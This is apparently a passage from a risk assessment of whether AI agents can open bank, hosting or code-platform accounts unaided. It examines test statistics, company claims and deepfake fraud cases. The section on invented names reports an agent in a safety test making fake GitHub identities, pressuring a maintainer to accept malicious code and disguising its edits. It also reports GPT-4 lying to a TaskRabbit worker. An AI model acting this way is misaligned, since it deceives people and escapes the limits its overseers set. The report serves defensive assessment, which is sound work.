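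Whether a low success rate matters in practice also depends on cost. The expected cost of an account is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 5 percent of the time, an account costs $400 on average. That might be worth paying if the account let the agent collect several thousand dollars in pay, but not if the provider closed the account after one small transfer.

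### How many attempts are enough

RepliBench scores in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* come from ten attempts at each task unless the institute says otherwise. An agent that fails all ten could still have a success rate high enough to matter a great deal.

The 95 percent upper bound is the success rate *p* at which the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

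An agent with a success rate above the bound would fail that many times in a row less than one time in twenty. The bound is about 26 percent for ten failures and about 10 percent for thirty. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent with a success rate exactly at the bound would open at least one account in 20 further attempts.

| Failures, with no passes | Upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one pass in 20 more attempts |
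|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,169 | 0.26% | 5% |

These are the worst cases that the test did not rule out, and the agent's true success rate may be zero. But an evaluator who argues that the agent is unable to pass identity checks has to account for the worst case. An agent with a 5 percent chance on each attempt has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20, and an evaluator needs 59 straight failures to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 5 percent. To show that the agent has no more than a 5 percent chance of any success in 20 attempts, the evaluator would need well over a thousand straight failures.

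A much smaller test, of ten attempts, can show whether the check stops at least half of the attempts. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail all ten in only about one in a thousand such tests. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence that this check still stops most of this agent's attempts, but they do little to show that the agent could never get an account.

If an agent passed nine of ten attempts, that would be fairly good evidence that the check stops fewer than half of all attempts. If the check stopped exactly half, an agent would pass nine or more times in only about 1 percent of such tests. It would pass eight or more times in about 5.5 percent, so eight passes would fall just short of the usual 5 percent standard.

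All these figures assume independent attempts under fixed conditions. Thirty attempts with the same false applicant at the same vendor are closer to one experiment repeated than to thirty samples of what banks do. Evaluators would learn more by spreading the attempts over several vendors, document types and agent versions, and reporting each group separately. Outside a test, providers would try to link applications, which would lower an agent's chances, but the agent could also learn from each rejection. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

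The formula also assumes that evaluators choose the number of attempts in advance. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This could save a lot of money on a test with paid identity checks. But if evaluators use the results to decide when to stop, they have to account for the stopping rule when they calculate the bounds.

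Published scores can also mix two measures: the average success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success in a set number of attempts. Evaluators should say which one they report.

### Limits on testing against real services

Evaluators cannot simply test an agent on a real bank. Many countries make it a crime to forge identity documents or deceive a bank to get an account, and a researcher's good intentions may not be a defence. Testing without permission could also break a provider's terms or laws against unauthorised access to computers. Evaluators must not use stolen identities, because a test could damage the victim's credit record or leave them to explain an account they never opened.

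The provider's consent removes some of these problems, but perhaps not all. A bank might need its regulator's agreement before it opened an account for someone who doesn't exist. The government that issues a passport has not consented to a copy just because the bank has. A test that went on to move money could raise another problem, because *SoK* points out that agents that carry out financial transactions at scale could count as unregistered money services businesses.

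The test could also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software or services they rely on). On 1 October it described new security measures for its evaluations and the work still to do. A live identity test would need an internet connection, a way to communicate with strangers and possibly some money, all of which a cautious evaluator would now restrict.

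These limits affect which results the public will ever see. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible research may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties, in which case the lack of such evidence would reflect a limit on testing, not the absence of the capability. This applies only partly to identity checks. A consenting bank could host a fairly realistic test of a single account opening, with invented applicants and a supervisor's approval. But nobody could responsibly let an agent gather accounts from unwitting providers for six months to find out how many stayed open.

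Even a well-run programme of live tests would probably overstate how well identity checks work, because the providers that volunteer are likely to be those that trust their defences. An agent looking for an account could go to a provider that did not volunteer.

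## Have AI agents opened accounts on their own?

Since 2023, several companies have announced that an AI agent can open an account, and journalists have often added that no human is needed. "On its own" can mean that nobody typed the details into a form, or that nobody asked the agent to open that particular account. A replication assessment needs a stricter meaning, which is that no verified person or firm has agreed to be responsible for the account.

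### What counts as a case

A case here is a usable account at a real provider for which an AI agent submitted at least part of the application. A sceptic would want answers to six questions about it:

- Who started the process? An agent that seeks an account while pursuing some other goal has shown more initiative than one that a customer told to apply.
- Whose identity did the provider see? It could belong to the customer or an employee, or it could be stolen or invented.
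- Did that person consent, and to what? Someone may agree to one account without agreeing to the next.
- Which steps did a human do? The identity document and the selfie matter most.
- What could the account do afterwards? An account that can only post comments doesn't pay for a server.
- Who confirmed what happened?

Identity and consent determine whether an account opening was delegated or unbacked, but they don't show whether the agent got past the check. If an agent completed the face check for a consenting employee, the account would be delegated even though the check had failed to confirm that a live person was present. An agent could also get an unbacked account without taking the check itself, if a human stand-in completed it.

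The evidence for these cases falls into four grades. An account opening is *announced* if a company says it offers the service but points to no actual account. It is *claimed* if a company with something to sell reports a specific opening. It is *checkable* if the company has released the product and its instructions, so outsiders can follow the procedure themselves. It is *confirmed* if someone who doesn't profit from the claim has records of what the agent did, or if the provider that opened the account verifies it.

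### Claims that leave out the customer

The oldest and most radical claim comes from CBiBank, which said it could open international accounts for AI systems (Fernandes, *CBiBank to offer AI-enabled bank accounts*, June 2023). The AI would manage the setup and later transactions, whether it opened an account by itself or used a trust account. The bank also endorsed the idea of AI systems forming trusts that could serve as beneficiaries. If a bank really did this without identifying a person behind the account, an agent could get one without deceiving anyone.

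The fuller version of the announcement, FF News' *A Global First*, names no AI customer and no open account. Its examples are two small businesses whose human founders carried out ChatGPT's instructions. It says that several AI developers were discussing possibilities with the bank, but not whom the bank would record as the legal customer. CBiBank's app listing describes the bank as an International Financial Entity under Puerto Rican law and advertises online account opening within 14 business days. The listing shows that the bank takes remote applications, but not that it takes them from software with no owner. Nothing public appears to show that the AI service ever ran, so the case remains classed as "announced".

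Two years later, ANNA Money, a British provider of business accounts, said it had used an AI agent to register a business through ANNA's ordinary website. IT Brief UK's *AI agent opens UK business account end-to-end at ANNA Money* (20 August 2025) reports that the agent entered the details, logged in, completed the identity checks, paid and submitted the application to Companies House, the UK's register of companies. ANNA then opened a business account with a virtual card. The company said the agent succeeded on its first attempt.

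ANNA did not say whose identity the agent presented, or whose document and face the system received. In *ANNA becomes the first UK provider to let an AI register a business*, written for the company's website, Nefedov describes the agent only as "acting as a human customer". IT Brief UK adds that the agent finished "without human input", but its only source is the company. Finextra's *ANNA Money proves LLM agent capability in UK company registration* is the company's press release, so all three accounts come from ANNA.

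The missing detail changes what the test shows. If an employee supplied a passport and took the selfie, ANNA demonstrated a delegated opening but didn't test its face check against an agent. If the agent completed the face check using an employee's details, the account was still delegated, but the check failed to stop an agent. If ANNA's staff had set up a test identity that the system would accept, the agent showed only that it could complete a long form. ANNA also ran the test on its own system and gained publicity from the result. Until the detail is known, this claimed opening should barely change an estimate of whether identity checks stop agents.

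### Where the human remains

Meow Technologies, a San Francisco company, turned the idea into a product. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) dates the launch to 8 April and describes agents opening business accounts "on behalf of users", with "no human required to initiate any action". The two phrases are hard to reconcile, because the process starts when a user asks for an account. By late May, Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) described banks' requirement for a human signature as a lock that "just came off".

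Meow's own early wording encouraged this. Its launch post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), listed "complete KYC" (know-your-customer checks) among the things a user's agent could do. Three weeks later, the chief executive described a narrower role in *Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture* (Arvanaghi, 2026). In that description, the agent creates a link to an identity check run by the financial technology company Plaid. A human follows the link and provides a social security number, a government identity document and a selfie, and the agent learns only whether the person passed.

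*Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), a July post, explains why the company set that limit. Meow isn't a bank. Grasshopper Bank holds its accounts, and US law requires the bank to verify each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. Crawford says this has to happen in a system that the bank controls or contracts for, and that a language model's working memory is a poor place to keep the data. He calls the Plaid check "the single human-touch moment" in forming a company through an agent.

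Meow's documentation for agents lists more human steps than that. It tells the agent to get two links for the user, one to accept the legal agreements and one for the identity check. After approval, the user sets a password and a second login factor, then signs in through a browser and chooses what the agent may do. Meow also emails the user a confirmation code, although Arvanaghi says an agent with access to the mailbox can retrieve it. The agent submits the company's paperwork, but a person still provides the identity document and selfie.

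In *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Cursor vs Gemini* (2026), Meow also tested its product by having four AI tools each apply for an account three times, using the documents of a newly formed US company with one founder. All four succeeded, with average times from 7 minutes 8 seconds for Claude to 9 minutes 42 seconds for ChatGPT. In a separate test with a company registered in the Cayman Islands, they took between 11 and 15 minutes. Meow writes that two of them needed "no human help" in that test, but it is referring to how well they extracted information from the documents. The same post says that Plaid handles the identity check outside the agent.

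In its post about that test, Meow lists the founder's government ID among the application documents and scores how accurately each tool read it, but also says that government IDs never reach the model. These statements seem to conflict, and an outside observer could find out which is true by watching one complete application. Anyone can check the procedure by reading the documentation and trying the product, but the speeds and success rates are still the company's claims.

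What an agent can do with the finished account is also less clear than the launch coverage suggests. In May, Arvanaghi described an optional "full autonomy" mode in which transfers go through without human approval. Meow's *AI Agent Banking Security* says there is no such switch and that the agent follows whatever approval policy the business has written. Meow's documentation for agents is stricter and describes every transfer as a draft until a person approves it. An agent can also create single-use cards that each spend up to $1,000 unless Meow has set another limit. The documentation tells the agent to confirm with the user first, but it doesn't describe an approval step like the one for transfers.

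Meow nevertheless treats a person or company as the customer throughout. Its *AI Agents and Business Accounts* says an agent should never become the legal customer, owner or signer of an account. Meow's *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* divides the process into three steps. The agent does two, and a human does the other, the identity check. In these cases the customer delegates opening the account to an agent, and the identity check works as intended.

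An agent needs less human help to open a hosting account. Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and software, announced on 30 April that agents could create an account, start a paid subscription, register a web address and receive the credentials to publish software. The user has to be signed in to the payments company Stripe before the agent begins, but no human has to complete these steps by hand, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026) reported.

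The agent picks a service from a catalogue, and Cloudflare relies on Stripe to vouch for the signed-in user. If that user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and issues credentials that the agent can use. Stripe also sends a payment token, so Cloudflare can charge the user without the agent seeing a card number. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, and must add a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one. By default, an agent can spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider.

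Stripe's assurance may be a weak identity check. Cloudflare describes matching users by the email address they use at Stripe, and doesn't say that Stripe has checked anyone's passport. Cloudflare also invites any platform with signed-in users to fill Stripe's role, in which case the identity check depends on how carefully that platform checked the user. An account opened this way is delegated if the signed-in user is real and has agreed, but Cloudflare might not find out if that stopped being true.

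### Accounts in invented names

The best evidence of unbacked accounts comes from a safety test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

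In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

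Nobody had asked the agent to open these accounts. It created the identities while working on a challenge. The people it presented did not exist, so they could not consent, and AISI had not agreed to back them. These were unbacked account openings by the definition used here.

These accounts were also the easiest kind to open. AISI's summary does not specify which sign-up checks the agent passed, but GitHub doesn't normally ask new users for an identity document. They typically confirm an email address and sometimes solve a CAPTCHA. The accounts let the agent post code and write to people, but gave it no money and no way to rent computing power. However, an account with a believable history can help win a stranger's trust.

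The evidence deserves the grade "confirmed". AISI reviewed transcripts of the runs with automated scans and expert analysis. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and helped remove what the agents had left behind. AISI had little to gain from the story, since it had to explain why its monitoring did not catch the behaviour sooner. Outside scrutiny is still limited. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, but it declined interview requests from Scientific American.

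The behaviour was less widespread than the number 19 suggests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the researchers as tying all the actions to "a few connected behaviors". Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The total therefore can't be used as a success rate for opening accounts, and AISI's summary doesn't give the number of failed sign-ups.

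The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in that setting. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI was not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often a deployed agent would invent people. They matter much less to whether agents can open accounts this way, because GitHub is a real platform and the accounts worked.

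Another agent in the same test left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. A provider that counts sign-ups would miss this reuse, because one account can serve many agents. An agent that can't open an account itself might still use one left by a more capable agent.

An early case also involved a weak check. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, in a test by the group that later became METR, had messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A CAPTCHA doesn't verify identity, so the episode provided little evidence about identity checks.

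### What the cases add up to

The table sets the cases side by side. For Meow and Cloudflare, it describes the procedure that each company has published.

| Case | Identity presented | Who did the identity step | What the account could do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBiBank, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | No known account | Announced |
| ANNA Money, 2025 | Not stated | The agent, according to the company | Business banking with a virtual card | Claimed |
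| Meow, 2026 | The business owner's | The owner | Business banking, with a person approving transfers | Checkable |
| Cloudflare, 2026 | The signed-in user's | Nobody at sign-up; Stripe vouches for the user | Hosting and web addresses, up to $100 a month by default | Checkable |
| GitHub accounts, July 2026 | Invented people's | Probably no such step | Posting code and messages | Confirmed |

Companies, including a US bank, now offer delegated account opening as an ordinary commercial product. Agents have also opened unbacked accounts, but the confirmed cases are on a platform that requires very little to sign up. As of August 2026, there appeared to be no public record of similar quality showing an agent opening an unbacked account at a bank, an exchange or a large cloud provider.

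These cases therefore give little support to the hypothesis that mainstream checks stop fewer than half of a capable agent's unbacked attempts. A capable agent could probably create a GitHub account whether or not it could pass a bank's checks, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In 2023, METR's agents often failed to open even an email account, but after the July runs an assessor can no longer assume that agents will fail at the first step.

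The lack of confirmed cases at banks is not strong evidence that none have occurred. AISI learned about the fake identities because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its own systems and its researchers could read what the agents had done. A bank would not have the agent's transcript, only a file on an apparently normal customer, and might conclude months later that a human fraudster had used false papers or a deepfake. Unless the agent's operator or developer came forward, the case might never be attributed to an AI agent.

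### When agent applications become normal

When an agent opens an account at a customer's request, that doesn't show it can deceive a bank, but many such openings could make deception harder to notice. Besides the document and the selfie, banks look at how the form was completed, and one filled in unusually fast or by software can prompt a closer look. These signs would stop being useful if honest customers often had agents fill in their forms.

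Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank receives 10,000 applications, 20 of them from agents with nobody behind them. If 30 honest applicants also use agents, 40 percent of the applications sent by agents have nobody behind them, and staff can review all 50 by hand. If 3,000 honest applicants use agents, the share drops to about 0.7 percent, and staff would have to review more than 3,000 applications to find the same 20.

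Meow is trying to bring about that change. In its May comparison, it recommended Claude for a fund administrator who needs to open ten accounts in one afternoon. A fraud team might otherwise question rapid applications from a single piece of software. Customers may also get used to software sending them links that ask for an identity document and a selfie, and check less carefully who is behind the request.

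Delegation also lets one human action cover more accounts. According to Crawford's July post, a founder who has passed the Plaid check doesn't repeat it when an agent sets up further companies under the same profile. This is convenient for someone who runs several businesses, but it leaves fewer chances to confirm that the founder is still involved. If the owner had stopped paying attention, an agent might be able to add companies using a check from months before. Meow's partner bank could still refuse the new companies, and the owner would still have to approve transfers under the rules in Meow's documentation for agents.

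A rise in applications from agents does not weaken the document and selfie check itself. Meow's process still sends a person to Plaid, and an agent without a willing person would have to deceive Plaid or find a stand-in. An official channel for agents could help banks if honest customers used it consistently, because automated applications outside the channel would then stand out. That depends on providers agreeing on how to register agents and on enough customers taking part. Until they do, a bank that sees signs of automation will find it harder to tell whether an agent is working for a founder or acting on its own.

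## What do fraud statistics and prices say about the strength of identity checks?

A bank can seldom tell whether an AI agent sent it a false application, but police and courts have records of people who sent false applications. Some of these people used generated or altered faces. Agents could use the same software, and an identity check that accepts an artificial face from a fraudster would probably accept the same image from an agent.

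Human fraud is still much weaker evidence than an agent's own success, because a person handles everything apart from the image. The fraudster chooses the bank, obtains the documents, learns from rejections and collects the money. As an invented example, suppose a person's false applications succeed 60 percent of the time, and an agent has a 0.7 chance of matching the person on each of those four tasks. The agent would then get an account about 14 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.7^4).

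The comparison could also understate what agents can do. The risk of prison deters many people from this kind of fraud, and those who do try it have limited time. Prison would not deter an agent acting on its own, and many copies of it could apply at the same time.

### Cases with known outcomes

The best-documented bank case comes from the Netherlands. In March 2026, prosecutors told a court that a man had used deepfakes to open 46 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The court convicted him in June and put the number at 47, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. The court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Criminals had used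 the accounts to withdraw cash and to run scams in which callers pretended to work for the victim's bank.

These were working accounts at a licensed bank, which had accepted the applications through its normal online process. In one case the passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man, and the bank opened the account anyway. It later noticed the mismatch and discovered the fraud.

We can't tell from this case how often the check failed, because the reports don't give the number of rejected applications. The check was nearly useless against the man if he applied 50 times, but it stopped more than 99 percent of his attempts if he applied 5,000 times.

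He also did a lot of the work himself. The judge noted that the face in the images resembled the defendant's and that the backgrounds showed places in three countries where he had stayed. Investigators found 39 identity documents on his phone. He had asked ChatGPT about getting around banks' identity checks, but nothing in the reports suggests that an AI agent ran the scheme.

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly made 38 attempts to pass video identity checks using the identities of more than 30 real people. He was seeking electronic signature certificates, which he allegedly planned to use for later fraud, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*. The company that issues the certificates had reported a series of suspicious requests. During one live call, the software altering his face failed briefly and staff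 saw his real face.

That failure made headlines, but Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that police haven't said how many of the other attempts succeeded. Investigators also linked the suspect to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. Most of the lines were in stolen names, and they came from physical shops in Murcia. An AI agent would have needed a person to buy them or another source of phone numbers.

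Reports on two Hong Kong cases give both the number of attempts and the number of successes. South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) covered the arrest of eight people, which police announced in April 2025. The group had allegedly used at least 21 lost identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, and 30 succeeded, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. That October, police described a second group that had applied 23 times to seven banks and stored-value payment services and succeeded 19 times, according to TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025).

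A Hong Kong case shows that opening an account does not guarantee access to credit. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reported in 2023 that a group had opened 54 accounts, though other coverage put the number at 20. The group submitted as many as 90 loan applications, but only four succeeded. Lenders may have checked income and credit history, which a face swap does not provide.

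| Case | Known attempts | Known successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO, convicted 2026 | Not public | 47 accounts | Unknown |
| Spanish certificate provider, 2026 | 38 | Not public | Unknown |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | 44 | 30 accounts | 68% |
| Hong Kong, October 2025 | 23 | 19 accounts | 83% |
| Hong Kong loans, 2023 | Up to 90 | 4 loans | About 4% |

The two high rates come from groups that police caught, and police are more likely to find a group that opened many accounts. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts. Five of them have a technique that works 80 percent of the time, and the other 95 succeed 1 percent of the time. The check would stop about 95 percent of all attempts. But if police investigated only those five groups, the published success rate would be 80 percent.

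However, the best-equipped groups may be a better comparison than the average fraudster, because the hypothesis concerns an agent with a leading model and good tools. Their results show that some people could pass remote checks at several Hong Kong banks more than half the time in 2024 and early 2025. This moderately supports the hypothesis that an agent could do the same, but only for similar checks. Experts told the South China Morning Post that Hong Kong's banks relied on photos and could not verify applicants' personal data, so the result may not hold where banks can consult a government register.

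The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assessed tools that such groups could use: 17 for face-swapping and eight for camera injection, which feeds false video into an identity check. Most were meant for creative work or entertainment, and none openly offered a way past identity checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *World Economic Forum: Deepfake Face-Swapping Tools Are Creating Critical Security Risks*. The researchers concluded that some of the tools could defeat traditional remote checks, but most attacks still left detectable traces. They expected such attacks to become easier as free AI models and cheap hardware improved.

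The researchers assessed tools rather than applications to banks, so their findings don't show what share of attempts a bank would stop. The security company Trend Micro and the payments company Mastercard took part in the study. Both sell fraud protection, which gave them a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the finding that most attacks remain detectable makes the danger seem smaller.

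### What the fraud figures count

Companies that sell identity checks publish some of the most quoted fraud statistics. They can count only the fraud they detect, so their figures are a poor guide to how well the checks work. Suppose a vendor processes 100,000 applications a year. In the first year 1,000 are false and it catches 90 percent of them, and in the second year 2,000 are false and it catches 40 percent. The fraud it reports would fall from 900 cases to 800, while the fraud it misses would rise from 100 cases to 1,200.

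| | False applications | Caught | Missed | Reported fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Second year | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 0.8% |

The reported rate falls even though the number of false accounts grows twelvefold. Conversely, a vendor that installs a better detector will report more fraud even if criminals do nothing new. A rise in detected deepfakes could therefore mean that checks have become stronger, that they have become weaker, or that criminals are making more attempts.

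Sumsub executives Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025) wrote that identity fraud volumes were declining worldwide while attacks were becoming much more complex. Sumsub sells identity checks, so reporting a decline goes somewhat against its interest and is less likely to be marketing. But detected fraud could fall because there are fewer attempts or because more of them go undetected. The claim about complexity is harder to evaluate, and it gives customers who believe it a reason to buy a more advanced product.

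Large growth figures can also come from a very small base. If deepfakes rise from 1 to 11 in every 100,000 applications, a vendor can truthfully report an increase of 1,000 percent. An assessor needs both rates, and preferably the number of accounts the vendor later found it had wrongly approved.

Government agencies and industry bodies have less commercial interest in their figures, but most of those figures don't measure how well identity checks work. The FBI collects complaints from victims of internet crime, and its loss totals depend heavily on investment scams and other frauds that may not involve defeating an identity check. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects reports of identity theft, including new bank accounts opened in the victim's name. That category is more relevant, but it misses accounts opened in the names of invented people, because the reports come from people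 whose identities were stolen.

Banks can see fraud cases that victims can't. In the United States, they report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. In the United Kingdom, members of the fraud-prevention body Cifas record cases in a shared database, and the banking association UK Finance collects data on its members' fraud losses. Interpol and Europol mostly publish threat assessments and the results of police operations.

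| Source | Attempts or successes | Denominator | Who may gain from a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-check vendors | Attempts they caught | Checks they ran | The vendor |
| FBI | Mostly successes, across many crimes | Population at best | Agencies seeking resources |
| FTC, new bank accounts | Successes that victims noticed | Population at best | Agencies seeking resources |
| FinCEN | Both, as banks suspect them | None for account applications | Agencies; banks also avoid penalties by reporting freely |
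| Cifas | Both, as members record them | None for all applications | Cifas, which offers fraud prevention to members |
| UK Finance | Mostly successful fraud and its losses | Card spending, for card fraud | Banks that want other industries to share the cost |
| Interpol and Europol | Operations and selected cases | None | Agencies seeking resources |

None of these sources gives the share of false applications that banks stop, so none is enough on its own to warn that identity checks no longer stop AI agents. The FTC's count of reports of fraudulently opened bank accounts could be a slow, secondary sign if someone divided it by the total number of accounts opened. A sharp rise in that rate would suggest that a larger share of false applications was succeeding, though it could also reflect more attempts or a publicity campaign that persuaded more victims to report.

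FinCEN could build a better measure from reports it already receives. In November 2024 it asked financial institutions to mark reports of suspected deepfakes with a shared search term. If it regularly published how many of those reports involved an opened account and how many involved a rejected application, assessors could see whether the share involving opened accounts was changing. The figures would still leave out deepfakes that no bank noticed. Cifas could publish a similar split for identity fraud.

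A more useful series would track accounts by the month they opened. For example, banks could publish the share of January's new accounts that they had identified as false by July, and the number of false applications they rejected in January. Each month's accounts need the same waiting period. Otherwise, recent accounts would look safer because investigators have had less time to examine them.

Counts of police action are especially hard to interpret. In May 2026, the Hong Kong government reported that a joint operation across several countries had frozen 101,989 bank accounts. The figure could include accounts that criminals opened with false documents, bought from real customers or took over. More police work can also raise the number even if identity checks have not changed.

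Court cases come too late to be a main warning sign. ABN AMRO began its inquiry in May 2025 and police arrested the suspect that December, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*. The verdict came 13 months after the inquiry began, by which time the bank might have replaced its check and the available AI models would have changed several times. The bank's discovery of the mismatch would have been a much earlier sign, but outsiders would have known about it only if the bank had shared it.

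### How a low error rate can still let an agent through

A check's false-acceptance rate, as used here, is the share of false applications that it accepts. At a rate of 0.5 percent, 1,000 independent attempts would yield five accounts on average. The chance of at least one would be about 99 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 0.993

This check stops 99.5 percent of attempts, so the hypothesis that it stops fewer than half is false. But an agent that could make 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly get an account.

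Limits on repeated attempts are meant to prevent this. Suppose a provider blocks a combination of face, document and device after three failures. An applicant with one combination would have about a 1.5 percent chance of success, and making 1,000 attempts would take 334 combinations. The Spanish suspect allegedly had more than 30 identities and 24 devices but made only 38 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, he would have had about a 17 percent chance of getting at least one certificate.

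The attempts also stop being independent if the provider links them. After rejecting a face, staff may check the next application from the same device or address more closely. The provider might also review accounts it has already approved, so one careless attempt could lead to the applicant losing several of them.

Errors can be linked across attempts in a way that helps an attacker. An average success rate of 0.5 percent could mean that every attacker has a 1 in 200 chance on each attempt, or that one attacker in 200 has a technique that always works and the rest always fail. In the second case, 1,000 attempts by a randomly chosen attacker still yield five accounts on average, but the chance of getting any is only 0.5 percent. An attacker with the working technique succeeds on the first attempt, so a limit of three attempts per combination offers little protection.

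The Dutch and Hong Kong cases look more like the second pattern, since a few people opened many accounts. Assessors would therefore learn more from the success rate of the best technique an agent could obtain than from the average. If someone shared that technique, other agents could start succeeding quickly, and assessors would see little warning in past averages.

A vendor's quoted error rate may also leave out deliberate attacks. Tests of face recognition often measure how frequently a system confuses two strangers who aren't trying to deceive it. A system could make that mistake once in a million comparisons and still accept a generated face much more often. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the testers tried to deceive the system, and which attacks they used.

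### What prices add

The price of working accounts can show that an identity check has weakened even when the count of detected fraud doesn't. Sellers have to recover the cost of failed attempts. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each working account costs the seller $50 on average. If the check weakens and half of the attempts succeed, that cost falls to $20, and competition should bring the price down too.

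The best public price data are for a much weaker check, confirming a new account by text message. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of getting past this check on more than 500 online platforms in 197 countries. Sellers use large collections of phone numbers to receive the codes for their customers.

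Average prices varied widely in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*:

| Country | Average price of one confirmation |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. This suggests that an identity check at one step can raise the price of accounts obtained at a later step. The increase may still be too small to stop an agent, because even in Japan a confirmation cost less than $5.

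The average price of a confirmation also varied by platform, from $0.08 worldwide for Meta to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so buyers who want to look local need a number from the right country. Some of the price difference therefore reflects demand for numbers from particular countries and may have little to do with how carefully a platform checks new users.

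Demand can also change prices over time. Before national elections, the price of a confirmation rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, though the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. An assessor could mistake such a rise for better checks. Comparing prices for the same platform across countries, or recording how many accounts are available, would help separate the effects of demand from those of checks. If prices fall while supply grows, weaker checks are a more likely cause than weaker demand.

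The Cambridge index records availability as well as prices. Sellers suspended confirmations with Russian numbers from September 2025, after Russia banned registrations by third parties, and a record of prices alone might have shown only a gap. The researchers say the index could also help track the effects of a British law against SIM farms, the collections of SIM cards behind this market. If British prices rose after the law took effect while prices in similar countries did not, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had made numbers harder to supply.

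Advertised prices can understate what buyers pay for a working product if it often fails. When the researchers tried to confirm US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At an advertised price of $0.26 with no refunds, a working confirmation would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one. Anyone tracking prices as an early warning would need to make test purchases to find out which sellers' services work.

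The index covers cryptocurrency exchanges as well as social media, but it gives only the price of the text-message code. An exchange account with a completed know-your-customer check could be expensive even if the code is cheap. No public index of comparable quality appears to exist for verified bank and exchange accounts. Isolated advertisements are a poor substitute because the seller may take the money and deliver nothing.

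An index of verified accounts would have to record how each account was created, how long it lasted and what it could do. Researchers could collect advertised prices without buying anything, but they could not confirm the accounts' quality without test purchases, which might break the law or fund identity theft. Banks and police could supply some of the missing information by reporting the prices they find in criminal cases and whether the accounts worked.

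### When people sell their faces or accounts

A real person can pass an identity check honestly and then sell the account, which limits what we can infer from its price about the cost of deceiving the check. Suppose a person will open and hand over an account for $100, while deceiving the bank costs $500. Buyers will mostly choose the person, and the price will stay near $100 even if a better liveness check raises the cost of deception to $5,000. If the price of similar accounts fell to $20, well below what people usually ask, cheaper deception would be a plausible explanation, but so would a larger supply of poor or desperate people willing to sell.

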